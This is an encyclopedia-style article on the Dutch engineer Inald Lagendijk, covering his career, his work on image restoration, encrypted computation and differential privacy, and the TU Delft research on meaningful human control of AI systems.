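# Inald Lagendijk on artificial intelligence, privacy and society

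## Lagendijk's career and public roles

Reginald L. Lagendijk (born 1962), known as Inald, is a Dutch engineer and computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He became known for his work in signal processing, the mathematics and engineering of extracting, cleaning, compressing or protecting the information in images, sound and other measurements. He then moved into privacy technology, and has spent much of the past fifteen years or so organising Dutch research on computing, including artificial intelligence (AI).

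Lagendijk's standing in the Netherlands rests partly on his research, but more on his institutional roles. According to his TU Delft staff profile, *Prof.dr.ir. R.L. (Inald) Lagendijk*, the international engineers' association IEEE made him a Fellow in 2007 for contributions to image processing, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2009. For almost ten years he was the scientist on the team that coordinated national innovation policy for information and communication technology (ICT), and in 2019 he chaired the committee that wrote AIREA-NL, a research agenda for AI in the Netherlands. His comments on Dutch AI policy are often about programmes he helped to set up.

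### From blurred photographs to protected data

Lagendijk's fullest account of his career is *Coaching connector*, a September 2025 interview from the ICT-research Platform Netherlands (IPN). IPN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the platform as uniting academic ICT researchers and advising on research priorities. Lagendijk recalled that he enrolled in electrical engineering at Delft in the 1980s, before computer science was a separate field, and that information theory soon caught his interest because it dealt with what data, information and knowledge are. Its main application then was the telephone, where the problems were how to send a signal efficiently through a cable and how to recover what a disturbance had destroyed.

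He joined Delft's Information and Communication Theory Group in 1985 and became an assistant professor before finishing his doctorate. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *R. L. (Inald) Lagendijk* dates the degree to 1990 and lists Jan Biemond as his supervisor. His thesis, *Iterative Identification and Restoration of Images*, dealt with repairing damaged pictures. In the summary of the book version, which has the same title, Lagendijk and Biemond (1991) described the feeling that the relevant information in such a picture is "close to being recognizable".

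The usual model of the damage is short:

g = h ∗ f + n

Here f is the sharp picture, g is the picture the camera recorded and n is random noise. The point-spread function h describes how the camera blurs a single point of light, and the star stands for applying that blur to every point of the scene. Someone who knows h can try to reverse the blur. But blur weakens fine detail without weakening the noise, so boosting the detail back to its original strength also boosts the noise.

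Lagendijk, Biemond and Boekee (1990), in *Identification and Restoration of Noisy Blurred Images Using the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm*, objected that restoration methods nearly always took the blur h, the strength of the noise and a model of the original as given, although in practice an engineer has to estimate all three from the damaged picture. They proposed looking for the values that make the observed picture most probable. The algorithm in their title starts from a rough guess at the blur and works out what the sharp picture would then probably look like. It uses that picture to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the guess settles.

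After his doctorate, Lagendijk moved to compression, which deliberately discards some of the information in an image. In the IPN interview he used the .jpg file as an example, asking what information should survive when a picture shrinks to that format. He did not invent JPEG, which is an international committee's standard. The encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites the 64 brightness values of each block as 64 weights, one for each of 64 fixed patterns that run from even grey to a fine checkerboard. This step loses almost nothing. The encoder then loses information by dividing each weight by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. In the sample table printed with the standard, the step is 16 for even grey and 99 for the finest pattern. A weight of 48 on even grey becomes 3, which the decoder turns back into 48. The same weight on the finest pattern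 becomes 0.48, which rounds to zero, so that texture is permanently lost. In a patch of clear sky nearly all the weights round to zero, so the file needs only a few numbers for the whole block.

The table reflects a judgment about what is essential, based on what human eyes notice. A different purpose would require a different table, since texture that a holiday-maker never misses may matter to a pathologist or a forensic examiner. Answering Lagendijk's question about essential information therefore requires first specifying what the information is for.

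Lagendijk's work on compression led him into watermarking, fingerprinting, cryptography and privacy. Once music and film fitted on CDs and DVDs, he told IPN, the obvious worry was that anyone could copy them. A watermark is a hidden mark in a picture or recording that identifies its owner or buyer. Watermarking conflicts with compression because the mark has to sit where a viewer will not see it, and that is where a good encoder removes information. In privacy research, the same question became "what is the essential information that I need to protect?" His best-known work in that field concerns calculating on data while they stay encrypted.

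This common thread across forty years also appears in an older document, which makes it less likely to be a product of hindsight. *Inald Lagendijk*, a profile on the lecture site VideoLectures that lists talks from 2009, already gives him a single "fundamental question", which is how to represent images, video and audio. The representation should be compact, easy to find in a large collection, robust against transmission errors, protected against unauthorised use, and good to look at or listen to. The profile refers to representation rather than essence, the term used in 2025, and doesn't mention AI, but the programme is recognisably the same.

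### The neural network as a compressor

Lagendijk connected this theme to AI in the 2025 interview. "In contemporary AI, a neural network compresses vast amounts of data," he said, and then asked how the network selects what is essential and how to represent so much data effectively.

The comparison is exact in one respect, because predicting text better is the same as being able to store it in fewer bits. A code built on a probability model uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the model assigns probability p, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1024 takes ten. The basic training of a language model adjusts its internal numbers to lower the average of this same quantity over the training text.

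The comparison with JPEG fits the finished network less well. A JPEG file is meant to reproduce one particular picture, whereas a trained network can reproduce only some of its training data, and its makers judge it mainly by how it handles new material. A committee drew up JPEG's table, which anyone can read, but the network's rule for what to keep comes out of training and is spread over millions or billions of numbers. Lagendijk left open the question of how that selection works, and the comparison is most useful for showing what remains to be found out.

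### The move to agenda-setting

TU Delft gave Lagendijk its Antoni van Leeuwenhoek professorship in 1999, and he was a full professor by the age of 37. About ten years later, by his own account, he began to look for something else. He had led large national and European projects, which led to invitations to join evaluation committees and steering groups. He asked himself where he could make a difference, and concluded that many talented younger researchers could supervise students and publish papers as well as he could, or better. He turned out to be good at drawing up strategic agendas and bringing people together. He called the change a conscious decision. He also turned down chances to move to industry because he wanted to keep teaching.

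Lagendijk continued to do some research. He has supervised or co-supervised more than forty completed doctorates, according to his profile, and his name is on papers as late as 2024, including one about hiding the routes of goods in supply chains. But since about 2010, his influence has come mostly through Dutch organisations that foreign readers are unlikely to know.

From 2011, the Dutch government brought companies, research institutes and ministries together to plan innovation in fields of the economy called top sectors. ICT got its own top team in May 2015, and Lagendijk was its "captain of science", the team's academic member, from then until December 2024. He told IPN that computer science had long felt like the "neglected child" beside physics and chemistry, and that having its own top sector and budget had greatly boosted the field's confidence. As further evidence, he pointed out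 that two of the ten key technologies in the government's National Technology Strategy are computer science subjects. He was judging his own programme, however, and the strategy shows only that the field rose in the government's priorities, not that the top team caused the rise.

The organisation's later history makes it easier to judge how much power the post carried. The Ministry of Economic Affairs ended the top-sector policy on 1 January 2026 in favour of an industrial policy for six growth markets, and the ICT top sector became Digital Holland. Its director, Frits Grotenhuis, explained in IPN's *Renewed national innovation policy* (2026) that Digital Holland has only a small research budget and mainly works to align other parties and steer their money towards shared aims. He also said that in practice not much would change for the ICT sector. If that is a fair picture of the earlier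 years too, a captain of science had few grants to hand out but had a say in what the people with grants talked about.

Two more organisations deal specifically with AI. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) was an alliance of companies, public bodies and researchers that aimed to speed up AI development in the country. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, it was founded in 2019 by the employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, the economics ministry, the research institute TNO, and companies such as Philips, Ahold Delhaize and IBM. AiNed began in 2018 as an initiative for a national AI strategy and in 2021 became a programme of the National Growth Fund, a government fund for investments meant to strengthen the economy in the long run. AiNed funds innovation labs, research grants, projects by smaller companies, and laboratories for the ethical, legal and social aspects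 of AI (OECD, 2025). NL AIC and AiNed merged on 1 January 2025 to form AIC4NL. According to a government paper on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, the new body is meant to strengthen public-private cooperation and encourage responsible, human-centred AI.

Lagendijk was involved in nearly every stage. He took part in the 2018 initiative, sat on the task force that prepared the coalition in 2018 and 2019, belonged to the coalition's strategy team in 2020 and 2021, and joined the AiNed board in 2022. He therefore knows first-hand how Dutch AI policy came about. He also helped design and govern the programmes that would spend the additional public money he calls for.

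### Computing-based Society

In December 2017 TU Delft appointed Lagendijk Distinguished Professor in Computing-based Society. The university reserves the title for full professors who are figureheads of their field within and outside the university, and he was the fifth to hold it. TU Delft's announcement, *Inald Lagendijk has been appointed Distinguished Professor* (2018), credits him with "designing and defining" the new focus area but does not define it.

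The closest thing to a definition of "Computing-based Society" is his work at the same time for The Digital Society, a joint research programme of the Dutch universities that he coordinated with two others. Its seven themes were citizenship and democracy, responsible data science, health, education, work, cities, and security. In an undated interview about the programme, Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *Inald Lagendijk*, he argued that people construct digitisation and should therefore consider carefully what they want from it. He wanted the disciplines to compare their views of the same subject, such as how an engineer and an economist each see democracy, or which aspects of big data a sociologist or a lawyer would raise. Judging by this work, "Computing-based Society" means the study of how computing affects public life, together with the design of systems that take those effects into account, though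 this is an interpretation of the programme and not his own definition.

No dated list of his posts in 2026 has been found. In September 2025 IPN still presented him as Distinguished Professor at Delft, and he expected to retire from the university "in a couple of years". In November 2024 his university profile also listed him as chair of the advisory committee of Robust, an NWO programme on trustworthy AI, and as a board member of the consortium that carries out the ICT innovation agenda. It is uncertain whether he still holds either position. The post of captain of science has ended, and AiNed, on whose board he sat, has become part of AIC4NL. He was also a founding board member of the Netherlands Academy of Engineering.

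### The public record

Lagendijk has spoken publicly mostly to specialist audiences, through university publications and the trade press. The university publications include the Digital Society interview and TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, which quotes him on AiTech, the Delft research programme on meaningful human control. In the trade press, the journalist Erik te Roller (2019) interviewed him for Research Professional News about Dutch spending on AI.

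He has also been a regular speaker. He gave TU Delft's anniversary lecture in 2008, titled *Get Real! Reflections on Trustworthy Virtuality*, and ECP, the Dutch digital-society platform, has a speaker's page for him, *prof.dr.ir. Inald Lagendijk*. TU Delft reported that he presented AIREA-NL with Natali Helberger and Maarten de Rijke in November 2019. In July 2024 he opened the final event of the Dutch Blockchain Coalition, which TU Delft hosted. The committee reports are longer, but they record what a group could agree on, so no sentence in them can be read as his personal opinion.

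Searches for Lagendijk's name at the national dailies NRC and de Volkskrant, at the public broadcaster NOS, and in recent news found no article that quotes him. He may well have spoken to other outlets, but the media list on his own profile has only two entries: a 2009 item about ways to steal the secrets on a laptop, and a 2023 TU Delft announcement that the Academy of Engineering had named four of the university's researchers as fellows.

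## Computing on personal data without seeing it

Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a service normally has to decrypt the data before using them. A film recommendation site needs to know what its customers have watched, and a face-recognition system needs an image of the face. Once the data are decrypted, customers depend on the company to be honest and to keep intruders out.

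Much of Lagendijk's privacy research tried to make that decryption unnecessary. *Protection and retrieval of encrypted multimedia content*, a 2007 overview by Erkin, Piva, Lagendijk and four others, noted that engineers generally treated processing a signal and encrypting it as separate steps. The main text on the subject is *Encrypted signal processing for privacy protection* (2013), a tutorial for engineers by Lagendijk, Erkin and Barni. It presents combining signal processing with cryptography as a new way to protect users whose data end up on remote servers, and works through face recognition, grouping similar users, and recommendations.

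The tutorial relies on two tools. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so that the decrypted result equals the result on the original data. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

### Adding numbers under encryption

The scheme that matters most here is one that Pascal Paillier published in 1999. It is *additively* homomorphic, which means that it can add hidden numbers but cannot multiply them by each other. The person who will read the results picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, n. Anyone can then encrypt a whole number m between 0 and n − 1 by choosing a random number r, which must share no factor with n, and computing

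c = (mn + 1) · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after division by n².

With the primes 5 and 7, n is 35 and n² is 1225. Encrypting 3 with the random number 2 means multiplying 3 × 35 + 1 = 106 by the remainder of 2³⁵ after division by 1225, which is 18. The product is 1908, and its remainder after the same division, 683, is the ciphertext. Encrypting 4 with the random number 3 in the same way gives 1062. Someone who knows neither of the encrypted numbers can now multiply the ciphertexts to get 683 × 1062 = 725,346, which has a remainder of 146.

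The owner of the key decrypts 146 using 12, the smallest common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising 146 to the 12th power cancels the random part and leaves 491. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 14, which is 12 times the hidden number, modulo 35. Multiplying by 3 undoes the 12, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 1 modulo 35. This gives 42, which is 7 modulo 35, the sum of 3 and 4.

This works because multiplying (3n + 1) by (4n + 1) gives 12n² + 7n + 1, and the first term disappears because it is a multiple of n², leaving an encryption of 7. Multiplying a hidden number by a known one also works. Squaring 683, an encryption of 3, leaves 989, which decrypts to 2 × 3 = 6.

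Without the random number r, encrypting the same value would always produce the same ciphertext. A server could then encrypt all 256 possible grey values of a pixel and see which result matched the ciphertext it had received.

Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, so the toy key protects nothing. Real keys are much larger. The experiments described below used an n of 1024 bits, about 309 decimal digits, and cryptographers now recommend at least 2048 bits.

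Addition alone is useful. For example, an electricity network operator may need a street's total consumption without needing to know when each household is at home. The bibliography site researchr lists Lagendijk as a co-author of a 2013 overview of such methods for smart meters.

### Recognising a face in an encrypted photograph

Face recognition is a harder test because it also requires multiplications and comparisons. In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition*, Erkin, Franz, Guajardo and colleagues (2009) presented what they described as the first face-recognition system with strong cryptographic protection. Lagendijk was one of the six authors.

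In the paper, Alice, who might run an airport, has a photograph of a traveller, and Bob, who might be a police organisation, has a database of faces. Bob must not learn the traveller's face or whether it matched, because he could otherwise build profiles of people's movements. Alice learns only the size of the database and the answer, which is either a name or a yes or no.

The underlying recognition method, Eigenfaces, dates from 1991. It describes each face as an average face plus a weighted mix of standard patterns derived from training photographs. Each photograph had 92 by 112 pixels, so the method reduced 10,304 brightness values to 12 weights. Two photographs probably show the same person if their weights are close.

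Alice first encrypts each pixel separately with her own key and sends the ciphertexts to Bob. For each pattern, Bob subtracts the average face, multiplies every pixel by a number he knows, and adds the results. Paillier's scheme allows these operations on encrypted values, so he needs no help. He ends up with the traveller's 12 weights in encrypted form.

Next he needs the distance between those weights and every set in his database. If b is a weight Bob has stored and t is the traveller's hidden weight, the squared difference is

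(b − t)² = b² − 2bt + t²

Bob knows b, so he can compute b² directly and get −2bt by multiplying the hidden number t by −2b. The last term, t², is harder because it is a hidden number multiplied by itself. Bob therefore adds a random number to t and sends the disguised sum to Alice, who decrypts it, squares it, encrypts the square and sends it back.

Suppose t is 7 and Bob's random number is 20. Alice sees only their sum, 27, and returns an encryption of its square, 729. Bob then subtracts 2 × 20 × 7 = 280 and 20² = 400 under encryption, which leaves an encrypted 49. In the real protocol the random number can be anything in an enormous range, so Alice learns nothing about t from the sum.

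Bob now holds an encrypted distance for every face in the database and must find the smallest without reading any of them. Most of the paper's cryptography is for this comparison. To compare two distances x and y, both smaller than some power of two, Bob computes that power plus x minus y. The first binary digit of the result is 0 exactly when x is smaller. If the power is 8, for example, x = 2 and y = 5 give 5, or 0101 in binary, while x = 5 and y = 2 give 11, or 1011.

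To extract that one digit, Bob disguises the number again, and he and Alice compare their remaining pieces bit by bit with a second, faster encryption scheme. Bob secretly flips a coin to decide whether a signal that Alice sees means "larger" or "smaller", so she can't interpret it. He receives the outcome only in encrypted form.

The distances are then compared in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with the smaller of each pair going through to the next round. Bob includes the threshold for a match as an extra distance with the identity 0, and with 320 faces the process takes nine rounds. He sends Alice the encrypted identity that belongs to the smallest distance. If she decrypts a 0, nobody in the database was close enough.

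The team tested the system on the ORL database, which has ten photographs each of 40 people, all upright and facing the camera against a dark background. Eight photographs of each person went into Bob's database and the other two served as queries. The system identified about 96% of the queries correctly, the same as an unencrypted version. One query took about 40 seconds on a 2.4 GHz dual-core computer, or 18 seconds if the computer had prepared the random factors beforehand. Both parties ran on the same computer, so these times leave out network delays. Over a network, the parties would have exchanged about 7.25 megabytes per query.

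These results show that the protocol works, but give little indication of how well it would perform at an airport. Everyone in the test was in the database, whereas very few travellers would be, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly match someone who isn't. The protocol would also have been too slow for a large database, since each additional face added about 0.054 seconds to a query and a million faces would have taken some 15 hours.

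### The speed of encrypted computation since 2009

The 2009 times are out of date. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition*, by Sadeghi, Schneider and Wehrenberg, reported substantial savings in computation and communication that same year. Since 2024 Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones to match landmarks in photographs against an index on its servers, a task much like Bob's. Multiparty computation has also been used in Dutch government. In *Secure multi-party computation*, the research institute TNO describes how it helped the SVB, the agency that pays state pensions, find pensioners below the poverty line who may qualify for extra income support.

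Searches found no timing from 2025 or 2026 for the same face-recognition task, so any exact speed-up figure would be a guess. In *Practical Secure Computation in the Client-Server Model*, a thesis from Lagendijk's research group, Vos (2025) writes that protocols exist for any function imaginable but that technical obstacles still hinder practical use, and sets out to remove four of them. Speed no longer rules out small, fixed tasks such as matching or adding, but large computations still take far longer on encrypted data than on open data.

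### Adding noise to what others may see

Encryption hides the inputs to a computation, but the result can still reveal them. For example, a firm could add up its salaries under encryption and publish the exact total every month. If one person left between May and June and nothing else changed, anyone could find that person's salary by subtracting June's total from May's.

Differential privacy addresses this problem. It is a mathematical limit, usually met by adding noise, on how much a published result can reveal about one person or record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A procedure A satisfies the limit if, for every set of possible results O,

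Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more probable. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as probable. A smaller ε requires more noise.

Lagendijk's later privacy papers, written with his doctoral student Tianyu Li and with Zekeriya Erkin, apply this idea to the transport of goods. *Privacy-Preserving Bin-Packing With Differential Privacy* (Li, Erkin and Lagendijk, 2022) deals with fitting packages into as few containers as possible. The planning software needs a list of the packages' weights, but a thief who sees the list can recognise a particular phone or laptop by its weight. The proposed method therefore disguises the list before the software receives it.

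One of its two methods groups packages of similar weight and adds random noise to each package's weight. The typical size of the noise is the range of weights in the group divided by ε. If the packages in a group weigh between 10 and 14 kilograms and ε is 1, the noise is typically 4 kilograms. The planner can then add a safety margin so that it seldom underestimates a weight.

On synthetic data, one setting with a moderate margin needed about 20% more containers than the true weights required, and about one container in ten was still overloaded. The method took a few milliseconds, while an earlier approach took minutes or hours. But it hides a package only among others in its group, which is a weaker guarantee than hiding it in the whole shipment.

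The difference from encryption is clearest in *Trajectory Hiding and Sharing for Supply Chains with Differential Privacy* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Lagendijk also co-wrote. Customers want to know when a delivery will arrive, so a company might show them where the truck is. A thief could then order something cheap and follow the truck to steal the expensive goods. Encrypting the location can't stop him, because he is a customer and has the key. The paper's system encrypts locations against outsiders, but it also shifts the locations that customers see. The shift gets smaller as the truck gets closer.

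Adding independent noise to every point hides a route poorly. The errors fall on both sides of the road, so a simple filter can smooth them out, and the result can be matched to a street map. The paper's method instead shifts each point in roughly the same direction as the one before, so that the whole track drifts towards the wrong streets. In tests with recorded journeys on a map of Beijing, a strong setting shifted the truck's recorded position by 6.4 kilometres on average. This put the estimated distance to the customer off by 4.2 kilometres, which according to the paper means an error of five to ten minutes in the arrival time.

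However, the formal guarantee for the directions is weak. Over a six-hour shift with a report every five minutes, the paper's suggested setting adds up to an ε of about 42, which allows likelihood ratios of up to e⁴², a nineteen-digit number. The paper accepts a large ε and argues that the method protects better against a realistic thief with a filter and a map. That may be right, but then the protection depends on the assumptions about the thief and hardly at all on the definition of differential privacy. The paper also leaves out motorways, where the truck could be on only one road.

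### What the mathematics leaves open

The face-recognition protocol assumes that both parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow every step but may study all the messages afterwards. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable because an airport and a police force both have reputations to protect and both want a correct answer. A party that breaks the rules could send malformed messages to extract information or spoil the result. Protocols that withstand such behaviour exist, but they are less efficient.

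Even when both parties follow the protocol perfectly, it does not restrict what data they use. Bob could fill his database with journalists instead of suspects, and the protocol would find them just as reliably and hide the list from Alice. It would also repeat any errors in the recognition method, including those that affect some groups of people more often than others. The protocol does not protect the people in the database from Bob, who holds their facial data unencrypted.

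Munn and colleagues (2019) raise a political objection in *Clouded data*, arguing that these techniques legitimise new claims to capture and commercialise personal data. An organisation that can promise never to look at the data has a better argument for collecting them. In the Dutch pension case, linking sensitive files helped to find people who were missing out on money, but the same computation could select people for a fraud investigation. The encryption is the same in both uses, so whether either is acceptable depends on law and policy.

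### FAIR data and FACT data science

From 2018 to 2021, according to TU Delft, Lagendijk was also scientific leader of VWData, a project on creating value from big data responsibly. The project was part of the Dutch National Research Agenda, a programme meant to bring science, business and society together. VWData promoted a broader set of standards, the FAIR principles for data and the FACT principles for data science, which also appeared in the Digital Society programme.

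FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. According to VU Amsterdam's *Make your data fair*, the principles date from 2014 and aim to get scholarly data used as widely as possible. Dutch and European research funders ask for them. Data can be accessible without being public, so a hospital's records can be FAIR if other researchers can find out that they exist and under what conditions they may use them. FACT stands for fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency, and concerns what people do with the data afterwards.

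The two sets conflict because it is hard to reuse data widely and keep it confidential. One VWData team addressed this by asking how competing organisations could share and analyse data only for an agreed purpose.

Lagendijk does not appear to have said which principles his privacy techniques serve, so linking them to particular principles is a matter of interpretation. They most obviously serve confidentiality. They can also make data reusable when the owners would never hand over a copy, but they do not make data findable, and a joint computation works only if the parties have already agreed on compatible formats. The encrypted face recognition was as accurate as the ordinary version, while the noise in the logistics papers led to extra containers and minutes of uncertainty.

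Encryption helps fairness and transparency the least. To check whether a system treats groups differently, an auditor usually needs to see its inputs and results, which encryption is meant to hide. The parties could run the audit as a secure computation, but someone would first have to decide that an audit is needed and what it should measure.

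## Meaningful human control: the 2022 paper and its four properties

Encryption can limit who sees personal data, but it does not determine who is responsible for what a system does with that data. Lagendijk worked on that question at AiTech, the TU Delft programme on meaningful human control that he directed from 2018 to 2021.

According to TU Delft, AiTech grew out of a walk around the campus. Karel Luyben, then the university's rector, had asked Lagendijk and the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven what Delft could contribute to the Digital Society programme. On the walk, they found AI already in use in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. Their colleagues were enthusiastic, but most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would lead to. Lagendijk observed that institutions were imposing codes of behaviour while paying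 little attention to how engineers could meet them.

The programme had 2 million euros, half from the university's executive board and half from four faculties. It had places for eight postdoctoral researchers for two years. Each applicant had to propose a project that raised awareness of human control, defined it in measurable terms for one case, and led to a technical application. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with "four or five examples" in which the researchers had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems.

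The public record shows few built examples. The programme's news page at TU Delft lists a 2019 symposium, papers on human rights in AI design and on estimating people's values, and a platform for searching job vacancies by task. The platform comes closest, but it was a master's student's graduation design. Individual postdocs may have built more than the page lists.

AiTech's more visible legacy is a research community. On 1 October 2024, Delft launched a research handbook on meaningful human control and a Centre for Meaningful Human Control (Mondai House of AI, *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control*, 2024). According to its own page, the centre brings together the expertise of AiTech and a related project on automated driving (Mondai House of AI, *Meaningful Human Control Center*). The launch programme lists David Abbink as scientific director and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert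 as co-director (AlgoSoc, 2024). The handbook's opening chapter, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), has six authors, and Lagendijk is not one of them.

Lagendijk also does not appear to have had a formal role in the TU Delft AI Initiative, a larger effort that coordinates AI research and teaching across eight faculties. Geert-Jan Houben has led it since December 2020, according to TU Delft, and the long list of posts on Lagendijk's TU Delft profile does not mention it.

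### Responsibility gaps, tracking and tracing

A responsibility gap opens when an AI system causes harm and no one can properly be held responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Those who could be blamed included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the company and the legislators who had allowed such cars on the road. In such cases, several people may seem responsible although none had the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires.

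The idea of meaningful human control came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to develop it into a theory.

The 2022 paper starts by rejecting the idea that having a human "in the loop" is enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop, but lacks the information to decide whether to refuse. Another operator may make a real decision but misjudge what the machine can do. Blaming either of them could be unfair, and could fail in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently.

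Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their alternative on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, as long as the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. That standard can also be applied to a process that runs partly through a machine. Some other philosophers believe that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape ordinary causes. A machine has no such power, so on that view it is hard to see how people could remain responsible for a decision they delegate to one.

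This gives two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

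A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a car slows down near schools because of a pattern in its training data that nobody has noticed. The car tracks a moral reason, but no one can take credit for that or would know if it stopped. If an engineer knowingly releases a car that ignores cyclists, the harm is easy to trace to the engineer, but the car does not track the reason to protect cyclists.

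### The four properties in a hiring system

The two conditions do not specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), including Lagendijk, tried to address this by proposing four properties that a system should have. The paper first circulated as a preprint, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published it in May 2022.

One of the paper's two worked cases is an imaginary but plausible hiring system. Applicants record video answers to the employer's questions. Software scores their suitability by linking facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and on their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who pass. Applicants never see their scores,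 and nobody receives an explanation of them. The employer wants to save money and hopes to make the workforce more diverse.

The team first requires a moral operational design domain, an explicit statement of the situations in which a system can operate and those in which it morally ought to. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. The paper illustrates the moral limit with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but should not. For the hiring system, the relevant reasons include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves. Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023) later devoted a paper to that interest, *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*. The software can score any video with a face and a voice in it, but the employer should decide before the first interview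 whether it ought to score an applicant whose facial muscles are partly paralysed.

Writing the domain down is easier than enforcing it. Engineers can keep a drone out of an area with a digital fence, and aircraft software can block commands that would take a plane beyond its safe limits. Fairness has no such clear boundary, and people disagree about where to draw one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore leave borderline cases to humans, who may also decide that a task is unsuitable for AI.

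People and software also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of the relevant human reasons. In an automated car, the dangerous mismatch occurs when the human believes the car is in control while the software treats the human as being in control. In hiring, the mismatch is over what a competence such as creativity means. An employer may think of creativity as proposing unusual solutions, while an applicant may think of a portfolio. The software represents it as whatever features of face and voice correlated with good evaluations in the past. If managers gave their best marks to people like themselves, the software may learn to score similarity to those managers as creativity, which would defeat the employer's aim of a more diverse workforce.

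The next property concerns the people who are supposed to intervene. The team takes its rule from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on cooperation between humans and machines:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car alerts its driver only at the last second, the driver still has authority over the car but is no longer able to use it.

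A manager who has the final say over the hiring software's rankings and approves 200 of them in an hour has 18 seconds for each applicant. That is too little time to watch an interview, and there is no explanation to read instead. The manager has full authority but almost no ability to exercise it, so the rule fails at its first step. If the company then blames the manager for a discriminatory rejection, it is using the manager as a scapegoat.

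The company could fix this by increasing the manager's ability, for instance by allowing ten minutes per applicant. But the same 200 decisions would then take more than 33 hours, which would cancel much of the saving from using the software. Or the company could reduce the manager's responsibility, but someone else would then have to take it on, because the team holds that only humans can be responsible. The obvious candidates are the people who bought the system and set the pace.

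One sentence in both the preprint and the journal version mistakenly reverses the first half of the rule, stating that authority should not be smaller than ability. The same section gives the rule correctly twice, and the examples fit only the correct version. If both versions held, ability and authority would always have to be equal.

Finally, the system's actions need explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link runs from a decision to its effects, so whoever sets the pass mark should realise at that moment that they are deciding which people will never meet a human interviewer. The backward link starts from an outcome. A rejected applicant in the scenario doesn't know their score, but if they complain, an investigator should be able to trace it to the pass mark and the person who set it, and from there to the people who chose the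 training data.

This is a stricter demand than the 2018 tracing condition, as the team acknowledges. It requires organisations to record the relevant human decisions about design, use and policy, as well as what the software did. But many people and several pieces of technology usually contribute to one result, so even a complete record could show many small contributions and no one clearly to blame.

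### The weight of the argument

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues started from the goal of meaningful human control and the two conditions, brainstormed ways of achieving them, and grouped the ideas into themes. The hiring system and the car are illustrations, not experiments. The paper gives reasons for thinking that the properties matter, but it doesn't measure how much they help, for example by comparing a hiring system that has them with one that doesn't.

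The paper has 13 authors, five of whom share first authorship. Lagendijk is listed last and is not one of the five. The order of names does not show what he contributed. Because the paper is a joint position, its individual claims are not evidence of his personal views.

The team calls the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each is a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one is not under such control, but the paper does not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. Even full control would not make a system ethical, because people can knowingly design or use it for bad ends.

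Leaving the threshold open strengthens an older criticism, which the paper cites, that meaningful human control is ill-defined and ignores the conditions in which people work. The four properties are a partial answer. Designers can use them to decide what to examine, and they are specific enough to show that the 18-second manager is not in control, but not to determine whether three minutes would be enough.

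Later work has not closed that gap. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) finds that the concept still lacks sufficiently explicit guidelines for safety-critical systems and that interpretations have been diverging, and he proposes a set of general principles in response. Liu and Xu find broad agreement on the ideal but no universally accepted definition.

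Some of the most concrete progress has been in automated driving. Calvert describes a model that scores how far each person involved with an automated vehicle can exert meaningful control, and Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) explored the concept in interviews with Tesla drivers. This work makes the concept harder to dismiss as empty. However, Calvert, Suryana and Kozlovski all work or worked at Delft, so their research is weak evidence that engineers elsewhere find the idea usable. Suryana also attached a proposition to his Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, stating that nobody will ever hear that a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

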